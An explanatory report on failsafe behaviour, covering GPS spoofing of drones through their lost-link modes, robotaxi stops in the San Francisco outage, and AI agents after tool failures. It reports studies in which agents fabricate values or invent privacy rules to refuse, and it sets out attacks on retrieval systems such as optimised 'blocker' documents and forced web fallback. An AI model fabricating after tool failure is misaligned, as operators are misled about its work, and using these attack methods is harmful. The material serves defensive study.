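If the pilot of a large drone loses the radio link, the aircraft follows a lost-link procedure, typically flying a pre-set route to a pre-set point and circling there until the link returns. A predictable route is useful because air traffic controllers who know it can keep other aircraft away. But an attacker who knows the route can jam the link and predict where the drone will go. If the drone follows the route by GPS, the attacker can then falsify its position and lead it somewhere else.

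Other fixed rules carry the same risk. *Tractor Beam* (Noh, Kwon and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2015 demonstration in which two researchers forced a DJI drone to land by faking its GPS position so that it appeared to be inside a no-fly zone.

### Steering a drone through its own failsafe

Noh and colleagues, most of them at the Korean university KAIST, wanted a way to remove hostile drones from places such as airports. Jamming makes many drones stop and hover, which is little help if the drone is carrying explosives. The researchers therefore looked for ways to lead a drone away and, with government approval, tested four consumer models. They assumed the defender could track the drone, identify its model and jam its remote control, so a hostile pilot would have to rely on the autopilot, which needs GPS.

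To study the failsafes, the researchers broadcast a crude false GPS signal, which at first acts as jamming. All four drones lost the genuine signal and switched to a mode that kept them hovering without it. They behaved differently once GPS seemed to return. The last column shows how far each drone's direction of travel differed from the one the researchers intended.

| Drone | When GPS seems to return | Error in direction |
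|---|---|---|
| DJI Phantom 3 Standard | Hovers, using GPS to hold its position | Under 20° |
| DJI Phantom 4 | Hovers, using GPS to hold its position | Under 3° |
| Parrot Bebop 2 | Resumes its planned route | Under 10° |
| 3DR Solo | Stays in the failsafe until the pilot takes over | Under 9° |

The two DJI drones were the simplest to steer. A drone that is holding its position treats any apparent movement as wind drift and flies the other way to correct it. If the false position moves slowly east, the drone flies west. The spoofing failed at first on the Phantom 4 because it was still receiving signals from GLONASS, the Russian satellite system. When the researchers interfered with GLONASS too, the drone accepted the false GPS signal.

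The Bebop 2 resumed its mission, so a false position to one side of the planned route made it turn to get back on course. The researchers had to work out how its software follows a route before they could choose its direction.

The Solo was harder to take over because its failsafe doesn't use GPS and doesn't end automatically. Once the failsafe is on, false signals have no effect, so the attacker has to avoid triggering it. That requires the gradual takeover described earlier, in which the receiver never loses its lock. The drone also checks the speed reported by GPS against the speed estimated from its motion sensors ten times a second. Each mismatch adds one to a counter and each match subtracts one, and the failsafe starts when the counter reaches ten. An attacker can prevent this by keeping the mismatches brief.

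Drones tolerate some mismatch because they often lose GPS for a moment between tall buildings, and a drone that abandoned its flight at the first mismatch would be of little use in a city. According to Noh and colleagues, manufacturers also designed automatic recovery for places with poor reception, without considering spoofing. Recovery accepts any signal that looks like GPS, so an attacker can cause an outage and then supply a fake signal to end it.

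The result for the Solo is weaker than the others because the researchers steered it only in a simulator, where they replaced the output of the simulated GPS receiver. All four models are also old, so the error figures are weak evidence about drones now on sale. The classification is likely to stay useful for longer, because every failsafe needs a rule for when it ends. The researchers found no drone whose GPS failsafe was to land.

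They doubted that a small drone could carry enough equipment to reject false signals. They proposed a traffic management system that would track every drone and take control of any that left its registered route. The system would catch a hijacked delivery drone, but it would add another control link that an attacker could try to jam or imitate.

### Capture without triggering the failsafe

An earlier group showed that an attacker could capture a drone without causing an outage. In June 2012, researchers from the University of Texas took over an $80,000 drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. They did so from about half a kilometre away, according to their Scientific American article *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace*, which calls the false signal "a nearly perfect forgery". *Drone Hack*, by Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, describes how the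 signal made the drone appear to be rising straight up, which let the spoofer's operator force it downwards as it corrected for the false climb. The same correction later moved the DJI drones sideways.

*Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) then analysed how much control an attacker could have over a captured drone. In their method, a false GPS velocity in one direction makes the drone accelerate in the opposite direction. Noh and colleagues object that the drone's direction kept changing in the simulation, which would be dangerous near buildings or aircraft, and that the simulated drone had no failsafe. Kerns and colleagues did suggest that an attacker could evade a check of GPS against the motion sensors by keeping the false path close to the planned one, but this limits where the attacker can take the drone.

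The criticism is fair for consumer drones, although the Texas team had already brought down a real aircraft. When the receiver loses its lock, some consumer drones wait for the signal to return, as they would after ordinary poor reception. They may therefore not detect a forgery cruder than the Texas one, which other researchers had argued would be revealed by the broken lock.

### Did Iran capture the RQ-170 this way?

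In December 2011, Iran displayed an American RQ-170, a stealth surveillance drone that had been flying for the CIA. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that specialists had jammed the drone's communications to force it onto autopilot, then falsified its GPS position so that it landed in Iran as if it were landing at its home base. If his account is true, this would be the best-known case of an attacker using a failsafe to steer an aircraft.

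The drone's condition fits the story. Shepard and colleagues note that it had only minor damage to its undercarriage, probably from a rough landing. The engineer blamed the damage on a height difference of a few metres between the real landing site and the home base. The method also combines two steps that are each known to work.

The case against Iran's claim is at least as strong. US officials blamed a malfunction, and Iran had an interest in claiming a technical victory. It has published no recordings or flight data that outsiders could check. Military receivers can use encrypted GPS signals, which an attacker cannot generate, and an aircraft of this kind would normally also have inertial navigation. An attacker might get around the encryption by rebroadcasting genuine signals, or by jamming them and hoping the receiver would accept civilian ones, but nobody has shown that either happened.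 The drone could also have landed largely intact by gliding down after a fault.

The White Sands test doesn't settle the question, because it used civilian GPS. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* says the loss of the drone "underscored — but not proven" the fear of spoofing. The Iranian account is possible, but the public evidence also fits an accident that Iran exploited afterwards.

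### Weapons that lose contact

The RQ-170 was a surveillance aircraft, but designers of armed drones must also decide whether a drone may still attack after losing its link. The US Department of Defense addressed this in Directive 3000.09, its 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. The rule in the original text covers semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, meaning weapons that attack only targets a person has selected. If communications are degraded or lost, such a weapon may still attack targets that an authorised operator has already selected, but it must not select and attack any others.

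The Pentagon replaced that text in January 2023. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, the new version requires it to break off or get further input from an operator. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the new version drops the word "human" before "operator" but still defines an operator as a person. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not cover a drone on a purely surveillance mission.

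The policy does not require a person to approve every attack, although *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) explains that people commonly believe it does. The directive also provides for autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention. These weapons don't need a person to approve each target, so losing the link doesn't remove a required approval. Much therefore depends on how officials classify a weapon, and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) says that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

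The 2012 rule gives an enemy a reason to jam, because a weapon that cannot reach its operator cannot take on new targets. Letting the weapon choose its own targets during an outage would remove that reason, but jamming would then take the human out of the decision. Pressure to allow such autonomy is growing. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 says future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

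The 2023 text of the directive may also no longer be current. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, an Argentine version of the same story, adds that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. That deadline fell in September.

An article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, discusses what evidence a weapon should need before it regains a permission it lost during an outage. Its recommendation is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." By contrast, the DJI and Parrot drones returned to GPS as soon as they locked onto a signal, even a false one, while the Solo waited for a person.

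### What counts as a safe stop for a car

A car cannot circle while it waits for a link to return, so its failsafe is usually to stop. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses "fallback" more narrowly than the rest of this report. There, the term means the response to a system failure, or to the car leaving the conditions it was designed for. Either a person takes over the driving, or the person or the system brings the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not continue its trip. At level 3 the system may rely on a person to respond, but at level 4, which includes robotaxis, it must reach the minimal risk condition on its own.

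UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car but can ask the driver to take over. It defines a "minimum risk manoeuvre" that brings the car to a stop. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the system starts the manoeuvre no earlier than ten seconds after the request. After a severe failure, it starts the manoeuvre immediately. The system switches on the hazard lights and normally aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s². At that limit, stopping from 60 km/h takes at least four seconds.

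Neither text guarantees that the car will stop somewhere convenient. Under SAE J3016, stopping in the lane can count as a minimal risk condition, even though pulling off the road would often be better. The standard addresses crash risk, and a car stopped in a traffic lane can still block an ambulance.

### Traffic cones on the bonnet

In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco found that they could disable a robotaxi by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet. The car stopped, switched on its hazard lights and stayed there until someone removed the cone. The group, Safe Street Rebel, was protesting against the expansion of robotaxi services and published videos of the method.

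The activists only wanted to stop the car, so they didn't need to deceive it about its position or supply false information afterwards. The car's response was reasonable, since an unexpected object on the bonnet could indicate a collision or block a sensor. Programming cars to ignore such objects would end this form of protest but make a real collision more dangerous. The attack is limited because it takes a person and a cone for every car.

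### When hundreds of cars asked for help

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and stopped hundreds of Waymo robotaxis. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask a remote worker to confirm it can proceed. The company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and says they worked in smaller outages.

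Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to California's utilities regulator. The first traffic lights failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. and resumed it the next day in most areas.

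The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections. But between noon and 11 p.m. Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, where 829 of its cars operated. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo says that some of the stops had other causes, including ordinary congestion. If only 829 cars were in the area, some must have stopped more than once, so KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the city's transport planning agency, cannot be right to describe the figure as more than 1,500 robotaxis.

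The consequences were more serious than the filing suggests. It mentions two cars that emergency workers had to move, and declines to speculate about the workers' experience. SFCTA's account of a March 2026 city hearing says that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the power cut. KQED reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for such problems. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed the hotline.

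### A fallback that everyone needs at once

Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent fault in the cars' software. A single car that stops and asks for help is behaving cautiously, but problems arise when too many cars share the same helpers.

Suppose a fleet has *N* cars, each car makes *r* requests per minute, each request takes a worker *h* minutes, and *c* workers are on duty. The workers fall behind whenever

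*N* × *r* × *h* > *c*

KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars. If all 70 were on duty, each request took one minute, and each car normally sent one request an hour (these three assumptions are invented), the fleet would make 50 requests a minute and the operators could handle 70. If a power cut made 800 of the cars send a request every five minutes, the total would rise to almost 200 a minute. Waiting cars make no new requests, so the queue would stop growing only when enough cars were standing still.

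The 70 operators are enough if cars need help at different times for unrelated reasons. In a power cut, hundreds of cars need help at once, so average demand is a poor guide to the capacity the fallback needs. Stopped cars also create more work. Stanford CIS, a technology law centre at Stanford University, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an operator might have to clear one car before another could move. That is difficult if the operators' system treats each car separately.

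A power outage, not an attack, stopped Waymo's cars, but someone who could switch off a district's traffic lights could also stop the cars without tampering with them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency services in an earthquake, flood or fire.

One remedy is spare capacity. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). KQED says a California law gave operators a deadline of 1 July 2026 to let emergency workers reach a person by phone within 30 seconds. Keeping enough staff for a rare emergency is expensive, and Waymo would not say at the March hearing how many people it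 had added.

Waymo's main fix reduces the need for the fallback. The company now gets an alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, and can mark a whole region as having a power cut. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes the company's director of product management saying that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

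A single message is much faster than hundreds of separate confirmations, but it removes a safety check from every car that receives it. If an attacker could forge the message, or Waymo sent it by mistake, many cars would stop requesting confirmation at once. They would still treat the lights as four-way stops and watch for traffic, which limits the danger. A car that has lost its mobile connection might not receive the message, and could not reach an operator either.

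Waymo can also take cars off the road before they need help. In November 2026 it paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Days later, ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported another pause ahead of forecast storms. Pausing in advance requires warning, which a substation fire or an attacker would not give.

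## What AI agents report when a tool returns nothing usable

The designers of drones and robotaxis decide in advance what a vehicle should do when it loses a channel, but AI agents often have no such rule. For *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues read the standard instructions that come with nine software frameworks for building agents and found that none covers how to respond after a tool fails. A developer can add a rule, but without one the model has to improvise.

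The easiest fallback is to produce an answer without using another tool. Suppose the accounts agent asks the registry for a supplier's account number and gets nothing usable. It can report the failure, or it can give a number anyway, by guessing or by copying whatever damaged text the registry returned.

### Signalled and unsignalled failures

A tool result usually includes a status, which reports whether the request worked, as well as the data. In a signalled failure, the status reports the problem. A registry that times out might return:

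`{"status": "error", "code": 504, "message": "Request timed out"}`

In an unsignalled failure, the status reports success but the data contain no usable answer, or only part of one:

`{"status": "ok", "data": {"account_number": "[REDACTED]"}}`

Ordinary faults can cause either. For example, a permission filter may blank out a field without changing the status.

Sethi and colleagues wrote 1,024 test questions about 16 fictional internal systems, such as a bank and a flight tracker. Each question asked for an exact value that only the tool could supply. The researchers forced Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to call the tool, which returned the same unusable result on every retry. They used eight types of failure, two signalled and six unsignalled.

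A larger Gemini model then labelled the answers. An honest report withholds the value and cites the tool failure as the reason. A fabrication gives a value without a warning, whether the model invented it or copied it from the damaged text. An unfaithful refusal withholds the value for a false reason, such as a privacy policy that doesn't exist. The researchers counted fabrications and unfaithful refusals as dishonest, a term that describes the answer rather than the model's intentions. A fourth label, for answers that give a value with a warning, applied to only one of 5,111 responses.

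In 336 of the questions, the requested value was outside what the tool claimed to provide, so a refusal on those grounds was true. The main analysis covers the other 688. The researchers used a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) like one a business might use, which told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned. Overall, 14.1% of answers were dishonest, but the rate depended heavily on the type of failure:

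| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | Success | 45.3% |
| Unreadable text in place of the value | Success | 23.3% |
| Outdated or expired information | Success | 18.6% |
| A response without the required field | Success | 14.0% |
| No data | Success | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | Success | 3.5% |
| Server error | Error | 0% |
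| Timeout | Error | 0% |

Each row covers 86 questions, so the zeros don't prove that the model always reports an error honestly. With a neutral prompt that didn't mention tool output, one of the 86 answers was dishonest for each type of signalled failure. The 45.3% is also hard to interpret because it includes answers that repeat "[REDACTED]" as if it were the value. A bank would reject "[REDACTED]" as an account number but might accept an invented number.

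The neutral prompt reduced the overall rate only to 10.2%. With three frameworks' standard prompts, the rate was 12.1% for smolagents, 13.4% for LlamaIndex and 24.7% for CrewAI, whose prompt has the firmest instruction to give a final answer. The CrewAI and LlamaIndex tests used a different procedure, so their figures are only roughly comparable with the others.

Most of these results come from one model and simulated tools, so they don't show how often real tools fail in these ways. The judge came from the same model family as the model it judged, and one person checked its labels on only 30 answers. Three other models also fabricated more often under the business-style prompt than under the neutral one, which suggests the problem isn't unique to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

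### Partial data that look complete

A redacted account number is easier to notice than a list with half its entries missing. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford tested four agents on 30 longer tasks that used real files, databases and a local web server. They made one tool call fail in a known way and compared the agent's final answer with the correct one. Each task had another route to the answer, so the agent could recover.

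In 2,100 runs with injected faults, the agents gave the correct answer 45.6% of the time, failed honestly 37.1% of the time and fabricated 17.3% of the time. The fabrication rate ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Fabrication here means any wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact, so some cases may be mistakes the agent would have made without the fault. This broad definition may partly explain why agents fabricated in 14.7% of runs with a timeout, whereas Sethi and colleagues recorded no dishonest answers after timeouts under their main prompt.

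Agents fabricated most often, in 38.3% of runs, when a tool call was marked as successful but returned only partial or degraded data. In one example, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The rate for data that really were incomplete is probably higher, because in 84 runs the tool's output couldn't be degraded and the fault changed nothing.

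This seems to conflict with the table above, where truncated results caused the fewest dishonest answers of any unsignalled failure. But Sethi and colleagues asked for a single value and cut the response off before it, so the gap was evident in the response, whereas a model can still calculate a total from half a sales table.

Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism silent ingestion. The agent accepts faulty data the first time it sees them and builds its answer on them, without retrying or flagging a problem. When a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. This doesn't fit well with the alternative explanation that agents fabricate under pressure, after many failed retries.

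After visible errors that no retry could fix, agents that retried three or more times fabricated in only 7% of runs. Retrying may not be the reason, because agents retried more often when a tool denied them access, and these denials led to relatively little fabrication regardless of the number of retries.

The researchers made the same tool call fail in 27 tasks and changed only what it returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it returned an explicit denial. They also gave the correct answer more often after a denial (60.5%) than with partial data (42.0%), probably because the denial made it clear that they needed another route. The effect varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and never after a denial, while the rates for Llama-3.1-8B were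 37% and 33%.

### Empty results and invented rules

An empty result can mean that the tool found nothing or that it failed. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave four older models tool results that were marked as successful but were empty, malformed or incomplete. Singh classed 56.6% of 396 valid responses as fabrication, four times the rate of dishonest answers in Sethi and colleagues' main test. However, the definitions differ. Singh counts an answer such as "no transactions found" as fabrication, although that answer is often correct when a database reports success and returns an empty list.

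The same answer is dangerous when the absence of a record counts as permission. Suppose the accounts agent checks each supplier against the finance department's list of companies with frozen payments. If a fault empties the result and the agent concludes that the supplier isn't on the list, it pays the supplier. Browsers that soft-fail on revocation checks make the same mistake.

Singh also found that safety language in the system prompt can lead models to invent rules. After Singh added a sentence about protecting privacy and confidential data, unfaithful refusals rose from 1 in 396 responses to 15 in 380. Nine of the 15 involved a medical records tool. These numbers are small, but such refusals could hide an attack, because staff who read that a privacy rule blocked a request have no reason to investigate the tool.

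### Working tools and newer models

Models rarely invent data when the tool works. Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, gave 19 models 750 tasks in which a tool returned a valid value that differed from the one the model was likely to remember. The models called the tool and then added invented information in 0.13% to 2.42% of tasks, depending on the model. They failed to make a valid tool call much more often, in 11.8% to 28.5% of tasks. An attacker doesn't need to cause an outage if the accounts agent skips the registry in this way.

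Many of the models in the failure tests are small or old. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They measured how often an agent recovered from a fault by retrying, finding another route, or stopping when no route existed. On average, the recovery rate was 37 percentage points lower when a tool returned well-formed but wrong data than when it returned an error, even when the prompt warned of tool failures.

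Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks with working tools but only about 6% when a tool returned wrong data. The warning raised the lower figure to between 25% and 28%. Zhu and colleagues measured only recovery, so some of the agents that failed may have admitted they were stuck.

Larger models may not solve the problem soon. Among the six open-weight models that Zhu and colleagues tested, a tenfold increase in size went with an 18-point rise in task completion but only a 5-point rise in recovery. This trend is rough because the models come from different developers and differ in more than size. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) also found that altered tool output was a bigger weakness for the seven models they tested than changes to the tool's interface, the user's request or the runtime environment.

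According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview avoided making things up in 84.8% of tasks that required a tool it didn't have, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 as less likely than previous models to invent inputs or falsely claim to have completed a task. However, a model can see that a tool is missing by checking its list of tools, so these results are weak evidence about how it handles damaged data.

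### Giving the model a way to report failure

Sethi and colleagues cut the rate of dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.87% by adding a short instruction to the prompt. Before answering, the model had to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`, choosing `FAILED` whenever the tool hadn't returned a usable value. Compared with the original prompt, 92 of the 688 answers improved and one got worse.

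With two other instructions, which only required the model to check the tool's result, the rates were still 4.5% and 6.5%. The researchers conclude that a model needs a named alternative to answering. This is plausible, but the successful instruction also listed examples of failure, including empty results, redacted placeholders and unreadable text. These examples cover most of the failure types in the test, so they may account for some of the improvement.

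Every tool result in the test was unusable, so the researchers couldn't measure how often the model would report a failure when the data were good. A company would need to know this before using the instruction, because false alarms would delay legitimate payments.

More dishonest answers remained when the researchers added the instruction to the frameworks' own prompts. CrewAI's rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1% on the half of the systems held out to test the defence. The rates for LlamaIndex and smolagents fell to 3.6% and 5.8%.

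Other software can read the status line and hold a payment if the line shows a failure. When the model wrote FAILED, the rest of its answer was an honest report more than 99.6% of the time, but it fabricated in nearly half of the responses where it left the line out. The payment software should therefore fail closed by treating a missing line as a failure.

Another option is to check the result before the model sees it. For example, a program between the agent and the registry could return an error whenever the response contained no valid account number, turning an unsignalled failure into a signalled one. Sethi and colleagues suggest this kind of conversion but did not test it. A format check like this would catch "[REDACTED]" but not missing rows in a list.

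### Why checks on the answer miss truncated data

Kaynar and colleagues tested a monitor that supervises the agent. After a visible tool error, a second, stronger model reviews each step and can give the agent advice. When the agent submits its answer, a program checks whether the main values appear in any tool result and recalculates totals from the rows the agent received. The stronger model then checks whether the agent has answered the right question. If a check fails, the agent gets one chance to revise its answer.

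The researchers used code for most of the final check because models are poor at judging whether an answer is true. In an early version of the monitor, a model could veto answers it classified as fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 39 rejected correct answers and 46 rejected wrong ones.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports a similar problem when five models judged whether agents had completed their tasks. On the tau2-bench benchmark, the judges scored no higher than 0.65 in any version of the test, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tended to trust confident closing language. A simple detector based on word frequencies scored 0.83.

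The full monitor reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. With partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the code checks alone didn't reduce it. Partial data cause no visible error, so the monitor didn't intervene in 224 of the 324 runs. The code checks also found nothing wrong, since $32,000 was the correct total for the rows the agent had received.

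An instruction to report unavailable data and never invent values reduced fabrication overall, from 17.3% to 13.7%, but with partial data the rate went from 38% to 40%. It didn't help there for a similar reason, since an agent that hasn't detected the missing rows has no cue to apply the instruction.

Letting agents reason in writing before they acted seemed to reduce fabrication. When the researchers removed that step, fabrication with partial data rose from 38% to 52%. Written reasoning may help an agent notice that a result looks incomplete, but it is not a reliable check.

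To reliably detect truncated data, an agent needs to know what should be there. A separate, trustworthy row count would have shown that the sales table was half empty. Signed manifests serve this purpose in internet routing.

### Why an attacker might damage data instead of blocking them

None of these experiments involved an attacker, so we can only infer what they mean for security. They suggest that an attacker who can either cut off a source or quietly degrade its results will usually gain more by degrading them. In the experiment that varied only the tool's response, partial data led to fabrication about 2.2 times as often as an explicit denial did. An error also gives the agent and its operators a reason to investigate that a result marked as successful does not.

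The attacker still needs the wrong answer to be useful. If the accounts agent invents an account number, the money is unlikely to reach the attacker. Truncating the tool's output can be more useful because the effect is easier to predict. Suppose the agent can pay a supplier up to $50,000 a month without human approval, and adds up earlier payments to check the limit. If some of the payment records are missing, the agent's total will normally be too low, and it may make a payment that takes the true total over the limit.

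Degrading a result is usually harder than blocking it, and an attacker who could rewrite the registry's responses would insert a false account number instead. An attacker who can influence how much data the tool returns is a more realistic danger. If a tool shows only the 100 most recent payments, a dishonest supplier could submit many small invoices to push its larger ones off the list. Overloading a database might have a similar effect if it returns partial results when a query times out. The experiments tested neither method.

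In their test, Sethi and colleagues made sure that the model had no other source for the missing value, so it could only guess, copy the damaged text or admit failure. The accounts agent in the invoice example does have another source, because the invoice includes an account number. If the registry returns "[REDACTED]", the agent may use that number, which the attacker supplied, and the payment request will look complete.

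## Which sources AI agents turn to when the best ones are unavailable

An agent that finds nothing usable in a company's own files may search the web, try another tool, broaden its search, or answer from what the model learned in training. It may also admit failure or invent a value. The web is the most useful of these fallbacks to an attacker because the attacker can publish a page there in advance.

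### How a retrieval system decides to search the web

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software looks up documents related to a question and passes them to a language model together with the question. If the documents are irrelevant, the model may base a wrong answer on them. To address this, *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Corrective RAG, a system that scores the documents first and searches the web if the scores are low. Many agents improvise this decision, but Corrective RAG follows a written rule, so we can work out what an attacker would have to do to trigger a web search.

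The system retrieves about ten documents from its own collection. A small model called the evaluator then gives each one a relevance score between −1 and 1. The highest score determines what the system does next. *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yalavarthi, 2026) lists the thresholds below for PopQA, a set of factual questions about people, places and creative works.

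| Highest score | Verdict | What the language model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.59 | Correct | Relevant excerpts from the system's own documents |
| Between −0.99 and 0.59 | Ambiguous | Excerpts from its own documents and from the web |
| Below −0.99 | Incorrect | Excerpts from the web only |

Yan and colleagues knew that web pages can be biased or unreliable, so their system prefers authoritative sites such as Wikipedia. But the evaluator measures only relevance, so it can give a false page a high score if the page is about the right subject.

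Yalavarthi rebuilt the system from free components and ran it on 1,385 PopQA questions about obscure subjects. The verdict was "correct" for 54.4% of questions, "ambiguous" for 27.4% and "incorrect" for 18.2%. Under the original rule, the system would have searched the web for the last two groups, or 45.6% of the questions, even without an attacker.

Yalavarthi also examined nine of the evaluator's scores. They depended mostly on whether the names in the question appeared in the document, and much less on what the document said about them. Unfamiliar names caused errors too. A factually correct document about the film *Titanic* got a low score, apparently because film titles were rare in the evaluator's training data. These examples suggest that an unfamiliar name could send the system to the web when it already has the right document, though nine examples are too few to show how common such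 errors are.

### Forcing the switch

Because Corrective RAG uses the highest score, planting one more document can't lower that score unless it pushes a better document out of the top ten. To force a complete switch to the web, an attacker would have to fill all ten places with documents that the first search ranks highly but the evaluator rejects. Getting it to add some web pages is easier, since the highest score only has to be 0.59 or lower.

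An attacker may find it simpler to influence the agent's search query. Suppose a fake invoice uses an unfamiliar version of a supplier's name, and the accounts agent copies it into its search. The evaluator may score the genuine supplier documents as irrelevant, and the system then searches the web for that name, where the attacker has published a page. Neither Yan and colleagues nor Yalavarthi tested this attack.

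Other systems could turn to the web after the language model fails to answer. The "blocker" documents mentioned in the first section can cause that failure. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, assumed an attacker who can add one document to the collection but cannot change the others. The document begins with the question the attacker wants to block, so that the system retrieves it. The rest of its text makes the model decline to answer.

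The main method starts with 50 exclamation marks and replaces them piece by piece. In each round, the attacker tries 32 random replacements for one piece and keeps the version that brings the system's reply closest to a refusal such as "I don't know". This took 160 rounds on average, or about 20 to 30 minutes on two graphics processors. The finished text contains no instruction, so a filter for prompt injection may not catch it. Ordinary prose sometimes worked too. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a blocker claiming that details of where a film was shot were "elusive", and the system gave no answer.

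The system retrieved more than 97% of the blockers for the intended question and none for other questions. With six small open-weight models, blockers stopped 28% to 73% of the questions the system had answered before, depending on the model and the test settings, even though most of the documents the model received were genuine. Shafran and colleagues also made blockers specifically for three commercial models, using ten questions. These blockers stopped 10% of answers from GPT-4o and 30% each from GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. These models are now old, ten questions is a very small sample, and blockers made for one model rarely worked on another.

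The attacker also has to know the exact wording of the question. An accounts agent that sends the same query for every supplier would make the wording easy to guess.

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) distinguishes two effects that a planted document can have. "Context contamination" is interference with how the model reads the other documents, and "information starvation" is the loss of relevant documents from the results. Blockers work by contamination, but starvation can also prevent an answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model instructed to answer only from the supplied text gave no answer when that text was irrelevant. The attacker in that study could edit documents after the system had retrieved them, which requires much more access than planting one.

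A blocker would probably not make Corrective RAG search the web. The blocker begins with the question, so it contains the right names, and the evaluator would probably give it a high score. The system would then keep using its own documents. Blockers are better suited to attacking an agent that searches the web after its document system returns "I don't know".

The full two-step attack is an inference, because none of the studies in this section blocks a trusted source and then deceives the same agent through the web. Shafran and colleagues demonstrated the denial step without a web fallback, and other researchers have shown that false web pages can mislead agents. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) includes related tests, in which a fake error message or one tool's reply steers an agent into a harmful action, but those attacks rely on planted instructions. Ma and colleagues make tools fail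 and watch the agent find another route, but their attack targets protective steps, which the next section covers.

### Good sources that go missing without an attacker

A trusted source can be unavailable even if nobody has blocked it. Many retrieval systems convert text into lists of numbers and look for the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) describes blind spots in this method, where the collection contains the right document but the search can't find it. The model gets no sign that it has missed anything, and it answers from its training.

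On the web, the right document may not exist. In 2018, Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" for a search that has few or no good results, often because the subject is new or obscure. Anyone who publishes a page on that subject can easily reach the top of the results. The accounts agent runs into a data void when it searches for a small supplier with no website. If the attacker publishes the only page that claims to give the supplier's bank details, the agent will find it even when there is no outage.

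Publishers can also create gaps by shutting out AI companies. Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, which pages they may visit, but compliance is voluntary. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared how robots.txt files on 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites treated 63 AI crawlers and related programs. They also tested whether the sites' servers refused requests labelled as coming from Anthropic's ClaudeBot.

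| | Reputable news sites | Misinformation sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed at least one AI crawler, September 2023 | 23% | 4.6% |
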